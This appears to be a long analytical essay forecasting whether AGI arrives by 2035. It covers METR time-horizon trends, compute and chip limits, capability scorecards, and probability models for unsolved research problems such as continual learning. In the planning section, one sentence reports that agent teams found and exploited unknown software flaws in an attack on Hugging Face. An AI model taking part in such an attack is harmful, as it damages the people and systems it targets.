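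A single large revision like this is unremarkable. Suppose a forecaster whose probabilities are sound gives an event a 20% chance today. The chance that they will ever raise it to 50% is at most 40%. The event should happen at least half the time once they reach 50%, so if they got there more than 40% of the time, it would happen more than 20% of the time overall. A forecaster who keeps making large jumps, especially back and forth, is putting too much weight on the latest news or publishing ranges that are too narrow.

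Some forecasters admit that their forecasts are unstable or may contain errors. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked again and found them close to Lifland's on both main milestones. They remarked that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Lifland and his colleagues also warn that they rushed the November update and that it may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn its conclusions.

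Barely revising a forecast can be just as bad. The Institute asked its panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that compares technologies. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. In those nine months, AI overtook several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026, so a larger change would have been reasonable.

The AI Futures team's revisions matter less for the 2035 question than the headlines suggest. All the medians the team gave in 2026 for an automated coder fall before 2035, so revising them within that period changes the expected date much more than the chance of arrival by 2035. In August, Brendan Halstead's model gave an automated coder a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, which he cut to 80% to allow for things the model leaves out. METR's report could add at most 20 points to that figure, however far it moves the median.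 A sceptic who starts at 11–14% could move much further, and so has more reason to find out whether METR or Naam is right about how much AI is speeding up real research.

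## Extending measured trends to 2035

If today's methods lead to AGI, forecasters can estimate when it will arrive by measuring how fast AI has been improving and extending the trend. This requires no theory of intelligence, but it gives a date only for the capability being measured, and only if the pace holds. Most forecasters who try it start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

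### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, ideally by a factor of 30.

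METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. A model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to task length:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the model's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line.

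A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

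### Why 80% success matters more than 50%

An employer can't replace a worker with a system that fails half the time, because someone would have to check all its work and redo half of it. An 80% success rate is closer to what a job requires, but still well short of it. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons, the length of tasks they complete four times out of five, were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models in September 2026 had a 50% horizon of over 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours.

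METR's curve also gives a rough estimate of how much a model's time horizon shrinks at higher reliability. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the same curve puts its 90% horizon at a thirteenth and its 99% horizon at about a two-hundredth. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have a 99% horizon of only about five minutes. This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't have enough short, flawless tasks to measure a 99% horizon. But if the curve is roughly right, raising reliability from 80% to 99% on tasks of a given length requires a fortyfold increase in the model's horizon, or more than five doublings.

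Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise an AI agent's success rate on long tasks. 80,000 Hours gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. AI can therefore keep failing at most long tasks of a given kind until shortly before it becomes useful for them.

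A model can still be useful to an employer on tasks at its 50% horizon, because its failures are partly predictable. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learns which tasks are in the first group can give those to the AI, but it still needs a person to do the others.

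### From three hours to a working year

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. Suppose the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, in line with the figure of about three hours from 80,000 Hours. It would have to grow 645 times to reach a working year, which is about 9.3 doublings. The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

- At four months each, AI reaches a one-year horizon in mid-2029.
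- At seven months, it takes until late 2031.
- At twelve months, it takes until autumn 2035.

A doubling time of four months is roughly the recent pace, and seven months is roughly the average since 2019. Twelve months is slower than anything METR has measured, and I include it only to show a pace that would barely meet the 2035 deadline. AI would fail to reach a one-year horizon by the end of 2035 only if doublings averaged more than 12.4 months, about three times as long as they take now.

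The forecast date depends much less on the starting horizon than on how fast horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's o1, which had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons kept doubling at the long-run rate, a model with a one-month horizon would follow 4.8 years later. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that wait, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

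The same is true of METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the work week is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is perhaps eight hours, which leaves about eight doublings. Counting from Astra's release in September, a four-month doubling time gives spring 2029, close to the earlier estimate of mid-2029. A twelve-month doubling time gives autumn 2034, a year earlier than before.

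### How the start year changes the answer

In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The dates in the last column apply each one to the 9.3 doublings above.

| Models included | Doubling time | One-year horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Spring 2031 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Autumn 2029 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Summer 2028 |

These are doubling times for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate.

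The choice of start year moves the date by nearly three years. The longest period has the most data, but much of it comes from before developers began training models heavily with reinforcement learning. The shortest period better reflects how developers work now, but it contains few models, and its estimate depends more on which tasks METR uses. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the measured horizons of two early GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. In March, after publishing the 89-day figure, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations.

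Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. In January METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ranged from under three hours to over twelve. The slope of the trend line should be more trustworthy than any one point on it, because a set of tasks that happens to be too easy raises every model's horizon. But the slope also changed when the tasks were changed.

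There is also good reason to think the recent pace is temporary. When reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the computing power for training, developers could increase that share much faster than the total. Now that it uses most of the total, the two have to grow together. For this reason, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year towards the earlier rate of threefold. Time horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, so the slowdown hasn't happened yet, but the predicted period has another year left.

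A second measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale instead of using task lengths. It is useful for judging pace, but no score on it corresponds to AGI, so extending its trend doesn't give an AGI date. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own index of this kind to estimate that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled.

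The start year matters here too, as does the choice of models. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look exceptional. Once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the data no longer support the argument that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

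For the next year or two, a doubling time of about four months seems the best guess, and Kokotajlo and colleagues used four to four and a half months in April. But all three periods in the table give a one-year horizon well before 2035, so a 2035 forecast depends more on whether the trend continues than on the exact doubling time.

### Why the doubling time may lengthen

AI improves because developers use more compute and find better algorithms. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms let developers get about three times as much from the same compute each year. Together, these increase "effective" compute about twelvefold a year, though several things could slow this growth.

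Chips are probably the hardest limit. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the leading AI chips. Production could grow quickly because TSMC's most advanced lines had mostly been making phone chips, and TSMC could switch those lines to AI chips. AI chips now use about half of that capacity. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories. These need lithography machines to print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

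Benjamin Todd, the overview's author, thinks that ASML, even at full capacity, might only be able to support 20% growth in chip production a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), down from recent growth of three- to fivefold a year. He takes the chip figure from remarks by Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor analysis firm, and says it agrees with a forecast by the AI Futures Project. This is one plausible scenario rather than a measurement.

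Electricity, money and staff could also run short. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%. Developers can afford training runs that cost $10 billion, but another hundredfold increase in scale would cost trillions of dollars. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and no company can keep growing that fast for long. Todd expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s, just as discoveries get harder to make.

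Some of these limits would loosen if AI revenue grew large enough. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the current price. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment in five years, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue would pay for far more. Even with that money, building factories would take time, and training lithography engineers would take years.

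Todd estimates that two years of progress would take three to five years under the chip limit alone, and five to seven if hiring slowed as well. His estimates roughly match the arithmetic. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency still triples each year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold, so two years of progress takes 3.3 years. If algorithmic efficiency also grows only 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), it takes about six.

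Suppose limits on compute and staff make progress 2.5 to 3.5 times slower from the start of 2029, and growth in time horizons slows by the same factor. If horizons double every four months until then, they reach one year some time in 2030 instead of mid-2029. If they double every seven months, they reach one year between early 2036 and late 2038 instead of late 2031. The limits therefore have little effect on a forecast based on the recent four-month trend, because AI would be close to a one-year horizon before the slowdown began, but they move a forecast based on the long-run seven-month trend past 2035.

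Two Epoch researchers, Sevilla and Edelman, expected an earlier but milder slowdown. In a 2025 podcast, they said that growth in the compute used for the largest training runs would fall from 5x a year to between 2.5x and 3x within about two years. Part of the earlier growth came from making training runs longer, which can't continue indefinitely because developers want to release products quickly and a run that starts later can use better chips.

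The pair still expected a run of 10^29 calculations by the end of 2030, about a thousand times the largest of 2025. That requires nearly fourfold growth a year, but growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year would give an increase of only about 100 to 240 times. The pair say developers could feasibly close the gap by using a larger share of their data centres for a single run. Either way, their figures support Todd's view that growth will slow, but do not support a fall to 50% a year before 2030.

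Infobae reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October, saw nothing in algorithms, compute or data that would be a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident about this, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it, as thezvi notes.

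### AGI by about 2032, or slower progress

In the 80,000 Hours overview, Todd uses these limits to argue that AGI will either arrive by about 2028 to 2032 or take considerably longer. A breakthrough is most likely now, while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest. Progress will slow unless, by around 2030, AI earns enough to pay for its next round of growth and does enough research to make up for the shortage of people. If progress slows, the chance of AGI in any given year would fall.

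If Todd is right, AGI is unlikely to arrive in 2035 itself. A median of 2035 would reflect a good chance of AGI around 2030 and a long tail through the 2040s. If AGI has still not arrived in 2032, a forecaster should push the median back by more than the number of years since the forecast. Todd's rough figures, assuming no major pause, are 40% for transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else. He says they can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

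AI would still progress a lot in a "slow" period after 2028. If compute grew 50% a year, it would grow 17-fold from the start of 2029 to the end of 2035, about as much as it does in two years when it grows fourfold a year. If algorithms also kept improving as fast as they do now, those seven years would bring about as much overall progress as four years do today. Going from o1's 39-minute tasks to GPT-6 Astra took only two years. So if AI is close to AGI in 2028, a slowdown wouldn't rule out AGI in the early 2030s.

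The argument is also weaker if AGI depends on a new idea that more compute may not produce. Todd replies that researchers use compute to run the experiments that produce ideas, and that they have found a new way to drive progress every year or two, usually when the old one was running out. There are only a few such cases, but they are why the trend has continued despite several predictions that it would stall.

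### What a one-year horizon would show

An AI with a one-year horizon at 80% success could complete four out of five clearly specified software projects that would each take a skilled newcomer a year. Few people could match that. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of about an hour and a half for the professionals they had hired, although they attributed this largely to how they paid them. Kokotajlo now thinks an automated coder needs a one-year horizon.

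An AI with a 2,000-hour time horizon would still not be AGI. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and experienced staff are much faster. On a few small problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 2,000 hours would take an experienced maintainer 110 to 400 hours. The gap would probably be smaller on a real year-long project, because the newcomer would know the project well by the end.

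Other kinds of work may lag well behind software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered areas including self-driving and computer use, often with weaker data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Work with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of just over two years if doublings take four months, or nearly seven years if they take twelve.

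Extending the trend to AGI also poses a mathematical problem. A system that could do every task an expert can, at least 80% of the time, would have an infinite 80% horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so either the trend speeds up before AGI, or the forecaster has to choose a finite horizon that is close enough to count as AGI.

Some forecasters expect the doubling to speed up, because they think a model that can manage a month-long project has already learned most of what a year-long one requires. The data up to early 2025 showed no acceleration, and steady doubling fitted them much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. But the same data can't rule out a later levelling-off, since the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like steady doubling.

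### Work that no program can grade

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of the gap between METR's chart and OpenAI's internal data to this difference. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure its effect by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation was new or the task required real-time coordination. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

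AI improved just as fast on the messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, its success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. If that holds for real work, messiness delays AGI by some number of doublings but doesn't prevent it. But even the messier tasks were fairly clean, and a program graded them.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models that can do a week of programming thus did poorly on tasks close to the work of an AI researcher.

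A failure at one date doesn't show how fast AI is improving, as its rapid progress in mathematics demonstrated. But mathematics is easy to check, and nobody yet has a trend line for judgment, so we can't extrapolate to predict when AI will have good judgment. This is the largest gap in any forecast that relies on METR's chart.

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, describes what happens if the gap never closes. In his slow scenario, AI improves only at neatly defined tasks, and by 2035 it has changed the economy about as much as the smartphone changed daily life. He also predicted that AI would struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours and that agents would disappoint users well past 2030, and both predictions already look wrong. His central claim, that training wouldn't carry over to work without clear answers,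 has held up much better.

### Benchmarks and the economy

Even fast progress on some tasks can have a small effect on a whole job. If coding is half of an engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets only about 1.8 times as much done, because the other half takes as long as before. A sceptic can therefore accept all of METR's data and still expect people to remain the bottleneck in 2035.

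The revenue of frontier AI companies is a useful check. 80,000 Hours reports that it grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold rate in the first nine months of 2026, to about $100 billion a year. If it tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion, the overview's revenue threshold for AGI, around the end of 2030. Average growth of about 65% a year would be enough to reach that threshold by the end of 2035.

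Revenue growth could easily slow that much. Ten trillion dollars is nearly a tenth of the world economy, and no company has ever had to sell on that scale. If AI stays weak at judgment, AI companies will run out of well-defined work to sell, and cheaper open models will push down the price of what remains. Revenue growth would then fall before METR's chart showed a problem, so a forecaster who relies on the chart should also watch revenue.

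## Estimating when the missing research problems will be understood

Extending a trend works only where AI is already improving. If models score zero on an ability year after year, a forecaster has to decide whether that weakness is a research problem and, if so, estimate when researchers will find the missing idea.

### Scoring models one ability at a time

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total score of 100 means AGI.

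*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the earlier paper's authors, sorts the gaps by whether they seem to need ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What Khoja and Hiscott think the rest requires |
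|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Almost nothing |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nothing |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nothing |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Engineering, mostly to improve perception |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Engineering |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | A standard breakthrough |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 | Engineering |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Engineering |
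| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Engineering |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Engineering |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Nothing in the table requires a paradigm shift. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Extrapolating from past progress gives a similar date. The total rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that rate it would pass 95 in autumn 2028. But a model that can't store memories can't score more than 90, and memory storage contributed none of those 30 points. Khoja's forecast therefore depends on solving at least half of memory storage, the only problem on which both models scored zero.

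There are no official scores for newer models. In August 2026, the web page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, thinks GPT-5.4 would beat 57 when running as an agent, especially on memory, but he did not run the tests.

The total is also a poor guide to what sceptics care about. The four parts of the test closest to their complaints are memory storage (10 points); avoiding hallucinations, or confident false statements (4); planning (1); and working out an unstated rule from feedback (1). GPT-5 earned one of those 16 points, and a model could reach a total of 85 without improving on GPT-5 in any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this and recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the score measures how many domains a system covers, not whether its abilities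 carry over to new conditions.

### Which gaps are research problems

A weakness is probably an engineering problem if known techniques already produce steady gains on it. The five weaknesses that sceptics name most often get quite different results on this test.

Continual learning means learning from experience after training ends. An employee is usually far more useful after six months than on the first day, but a model's parameters stay fixed after release, so every session starts from the same point. Developers compensate by giving the model a long context window (the text it can take into account at once) or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds hide the lack of continual learning. Long contexts are expensive to run, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

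Models do learn within a session. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked five models over twelve hours on 134 real-world tasks, and found that their average performance closely followed a simple curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent on the task, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time a model takes to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how sharply the curve bends. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling is 55%, t_mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93, so its performance rises from about 30% after one hour to 51% after twelve. If the curve holds beyond the twelve hours that ByteDance measured, a month of experience would add only two points to what Opus 4.8 learns in a day and seven points to what GPT-5.5 does, which is less than a good employee gains in their second week.

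Continual learning is the best candidate for a core problem. Khoja and Hiscott expect a standard breakthrough to be enough to solve it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the solution could be a small add-on module whose parameters keep changing as the model works. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that many ideas close to current ones might solve it. The history is less encouraging, since researchers have known since 1989 that a neural network tends to overwrite old knowledge when it learns something new.

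A closely related problem is learning from little data. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, first had to imitate 971,000 human games. At ten minutes each, that is about 18 years of non-stop play, far more than a human professional needs. Training is still inefficient in this way, but models have become much better at learning from a few attempts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC-AGI-3 tests this by requiring a system to recover from wrong assumptions and carry lessons from one level of a game to the next. The best models scored below 1% in spring 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that it used fewer actions than the median human.

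Inefficient training matters less where AI can produce its own practice material. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them, but can't do the same for a task like a hospital merger. Data efficiency is therefore still a research problem, though developers may be able to avoid solving it. 80,000 Hours thinks more pretraining and longer context windows might be enough.

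Long tasks without checkable answers are the hardest to classify. Some skill carries over from checkable problems. For example, o1 improved at legal reasoning, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it for that. In January 2026 the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences and was "garbage" after that. By May he said agents did in hours or days what had taken his finance PhDs weeks or months. But he is one customer, and financial analysis is easier to check than most management decisions. Feedback is also slow, because a strategy that takes five years to play out provides only one grade in that time. Engineering has brought gains so far, but it is unclear how far they will go.

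Reliability looks like an engineering problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less often. If one company can do much better than another with similar technology, the solution probably doesn't require a new idea. Solving the problem could still take a long time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if LLMs disappointed economically, he would attribute it to poor reliability. He compared them to self-driving cars, which seemed able to do everything long before people could trust them.

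Planning at several levels is now the least convincing candidate for a missing research problem. Organising a conference, for example, includes booking a venue, which includes comparing quotes, which includes writing to hotels. A good planner changes the larger plan when a small step fails. GPT-5 earned the full mark for planning, though the example question is only about planning a 14-day trip through three cities. Agents now do much more than that. A reasoning model makes a plan, then repeatedly uses tools to carry out a step, stores the result in memory and revises the plan. In the attack on Hugging Face, large teams of agents worked together to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

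The remaining problems are continual learning, data efficiency and perhaps unverifiable work. These may be connected. 80,000 Hours attributes AI's weak performance on long, messy jobs partly to its inability to learn from little data or keep updating, so one good idea about learning might solve all three.

### The dispute over breakthroughs

Dwarkesh Patel argues that a bigger breakthrough is needed, based on continual learning and data efficiency. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that models need a better grasp of the physical world. In 2022 he said that no amount of text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this with some consistency, and GPT-4 did so easily.

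LeCun's example was wrong, but he may be right about the wider problem. IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, measures whether models can judge if the events in a video are physically plausible. In October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. A model can evidently describe in words what happens to the object on the table and still fail to notice when a similar event in a video is physically implausible. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to bring large gains here, but they had no trend to support this.

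Some sceptics make the deeper objection that LLMs recombine the concepts in their training data and can't form new ones. One test they have suggested is to train a model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, and see whether it can use the idea properly after a few examples. This would be expensive, and the best available evidence comes from mathematics. Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 unsolved research problems, and by September 2026 it counted six that AI had solved. That would have seemed very unlikely a few years ago, but a proof can be new without containing a new concept, so these solutions don't settle whether LLMs can form new concepts.

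Someone can believe that AGI requires a missing breakthrough without forecasting a late date. LeCun, for example, said in 2025 that AGI was probably several years away and might not take decades.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that AI tends to overcome named barriers within a couple of years. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* provides an unusually clean case, because François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, said in advance that rapid gains on it would be real progress towards AGI. The gains came within six months. But the general claim depends on which barriers one counts:

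| Barrier | Named | Overcome | Years it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | 2012 | 2023 | 11 |
| LeCun's object on a table | 2022 | 2023 | 1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in that set | July 2025 | September 2026 | 1.2 |
| Learning unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | Spring 2026 | September 2026, for the most part | 0.5 |
| Learning without overwriting old knowledge | 1989 | Not yet | 37 so far |

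Four of these barriers fell, after standing for a total of 13.7 years. That is a rate of 0.29 barriers per year of waiting, which gives a median wait of 2.4 years, or "a couple of years". Including the barrier that still stands raises the total to about 51 years and the median wait to nearly nine. The five cases are hand-picked, so neither median is a reliable estimate, but the comparison shows that counting only the barriers that fell makes the estimated wait too short.

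The optimists' record is also biased toward barriers that can be tested. People can name a barrier precisely only when they can write a test for it, and developers are good at training models to pass tests. The record is therefore most relevant to weaknesses like reliability and planning. It is less relevant to continual learning, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero even though most of the other abilities improved.

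Optimists also point to the new drivers of progress that researchers find every year or two. 80,000 Hours distinguishes these from deeper advances, such as deep learning and the transformer, which have arrived about once a decade. Much of the disagreement between Khoja and Patel is about which of the two continual learning needs, and the answer makes a big difference to the estimated date.

### Dating a discovery nobody has made

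The simplest method assumes that a problem has the same chance of being solved in every year. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that researchers understand the problem within *t* years is:

P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Suppose the median wait for solving a research problem is ten years and researchers have eight, until late 2034, leaving about a year to build AGI before the deadline. The chance of solving the problem in time is then 1 − 2^(−0.8), or 43%. If AGI requires solving three such problems and they are independent, the chance of solving them all in time is 0.43³, or 8%. If one idea solves all three, the chance is still 43%.

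| Median wait for each problem | One problem, or several with one solution | Three independent problems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 84% | 60% |
| 5 years | 67% | 30% |
| 10 years | 43% | 8% |
| 20 years | 24% | 1% |

The waits are illustrative, but the gap between the columns is important. If AGI depends on three independent problems, each "about a decade away", researchers have to wait for the slowest of the three. The median wait for that is 23 years, which gives 2049, although someone who made those three estimates might naturally conclude that AGI is about a decade away too.

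Real problems probably fall between the two columns. If there is a 50% chance that one idea solves all three, the overall chance by late 2034 is about 25%. Even if the problems don't share a solution, a forecaster who misjudges the difficulty of one will probably misjudge the others in the same direction. Suppose there are even odds that all three have a median wait of five years or that all three have a median wait of twenty. Each problem alone then has a 46% chance of being solved within eight years. The chance of solving all three in that time is 16%, the average of 30% for the shorter wait and 1% for the longer one. Treating the problems as independent and multiplying their individual chances would give only 10%.

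A guessed median wait is still a guess. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, shows how to use the record of failure instead. The forecaster picks *f*, the chance of success in the first year anyone tried, and lowers the yearly chance after each year without success. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *k* is:

P = k / (n + k + 1/f − 1)

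Davidson applied this approach to AGI as a whole, but it also works for a single problem. Continual learning has remained unsolved for 37 years, since 1989. If the chance of solving it in the first year was one half, as in Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of solving it within the next eight years is 8/46, or 17%. If the first-year chance was one in fifty, it is about 9%.

Those figures assume the discovery was as likely in 1990 as in 2026, although the field is now much bigger. Davidson also measured time by research effort. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of machine-learning papers per year has roughly doubled every two years. If that continues, researchers will write 15 times as many papers in the next eight years as in all the years before. The same reasoning then gives a 94% chance of success (leaving out *f*, which matters little after so many papers). If output stays at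 today's level, the chance is 73%.

The same record of failure supports estimates from 9% to 94%, depending on whether we count years or papers. Counting papers surely gives too high an estimate, because most of them have nothing to do with continual learning and later ideas tend to be harder to find. Counting years gives too low an estimate, because for most of those 37 years nobody working on memory had a budget comparable to those of Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Amodei, all of whom Khoja and Hiscott cite on its importance.

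A forecaster can also count past insights and assume that new ones will arrive at the same rate. If deep advances come every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in eight years is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%. This is higher than 43% because a few very long gaps raise the average, so the median wait is only seven years. The chance of three or more deep advances in eight years is 5%. New drivers come much faster, at about one every 18 months, so researchers would find about five in eight years. If one driver in five addressed continual learning, the chance of solving it would be 66%. The one-in-five fraction is invented and could be much lower, because the drivers that took GPT-4 to GPT-5 did not improve memory storage.

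The ten-year figure may also rest on only two advances in about twenty years. If so, the true average gap between advances could plausibly be anywhere from three to eighty years, and the chance of a deep advance by late 2034 is between 9% and 94%, coincidentally the same range as before. With so little evidence, a 43% chance for continual learning is a reasonable starting point. It is probably a little low because companies now spend so much money on the problem, and AI that contributes its own ideas would raise it further.

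### How these estimates go wrong

People usually identify the missing problems from what current models fail at. As models improve, people cross off solved problems and add newly visible ones, so the list can stay short and about the same length for years. Sceptics may then conclude that there has been no progress, and optimists that only a few problems remain. Counts of past insights can also mislead, because historians remember the ideas that worked and can decide afterwards which were fundamental. This makes discovery look more regular than it felt at the time.

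The remedy is to list the missing problems now, with a test for each. For continual learning, the test might be whether a model that has spent six months in a job clearly outperforms a fresh copy given the same notes. People may still argue over the results, as they did after Chollet named his test in advance and models soon did well on it. They still disagree about how much closer AGI is.

A list of missing problems can also be too short. When models couldn't hold a coherent conversation, nobody could see how badly they needed long-term memory, and solving continual learning may reveal another problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance of one more hidden problem, with the same median wait of ten years, that researchers can't start on until they have solved the first. If it exists, the chance of solving both within eight years is 11%, so the overall chance falls from 43% to 27%. Several hidden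 problems would reduce it much more. Sceptics are right that most forecasts leave out hidden problems, but it is hard to assign a probability to a problem nobody can describe.

A problem can go away without researchers understanding it, and the opposite error is to assume that they have to understand it first. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas in 2012 because he thought shortcuts couldn't solve them and a system would need to understand language. GPT-4 solved them after developers applied far more computing power to existing methods, without anyone discovering a theory of common sense. By the definition used here, common sense was never a core problem, but in 2012 a careful forecaster would probably have listed it as one.

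The same could happen with continual learning. Context windows might grow until a model can keep a year of work in view, with enough training to use it well. If there is a 30% chance of that by late 2034, and otherwise a 43% chance that researchers find a real solution, there is a 60% chance that the problem no longer holds AGI back by then. If scaling removes the problem, there would be no date of understanding to forecast, because researchers would only find out it was gone when models stopped failing at continual learning.

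## The argument that little work separates understanding from AGI

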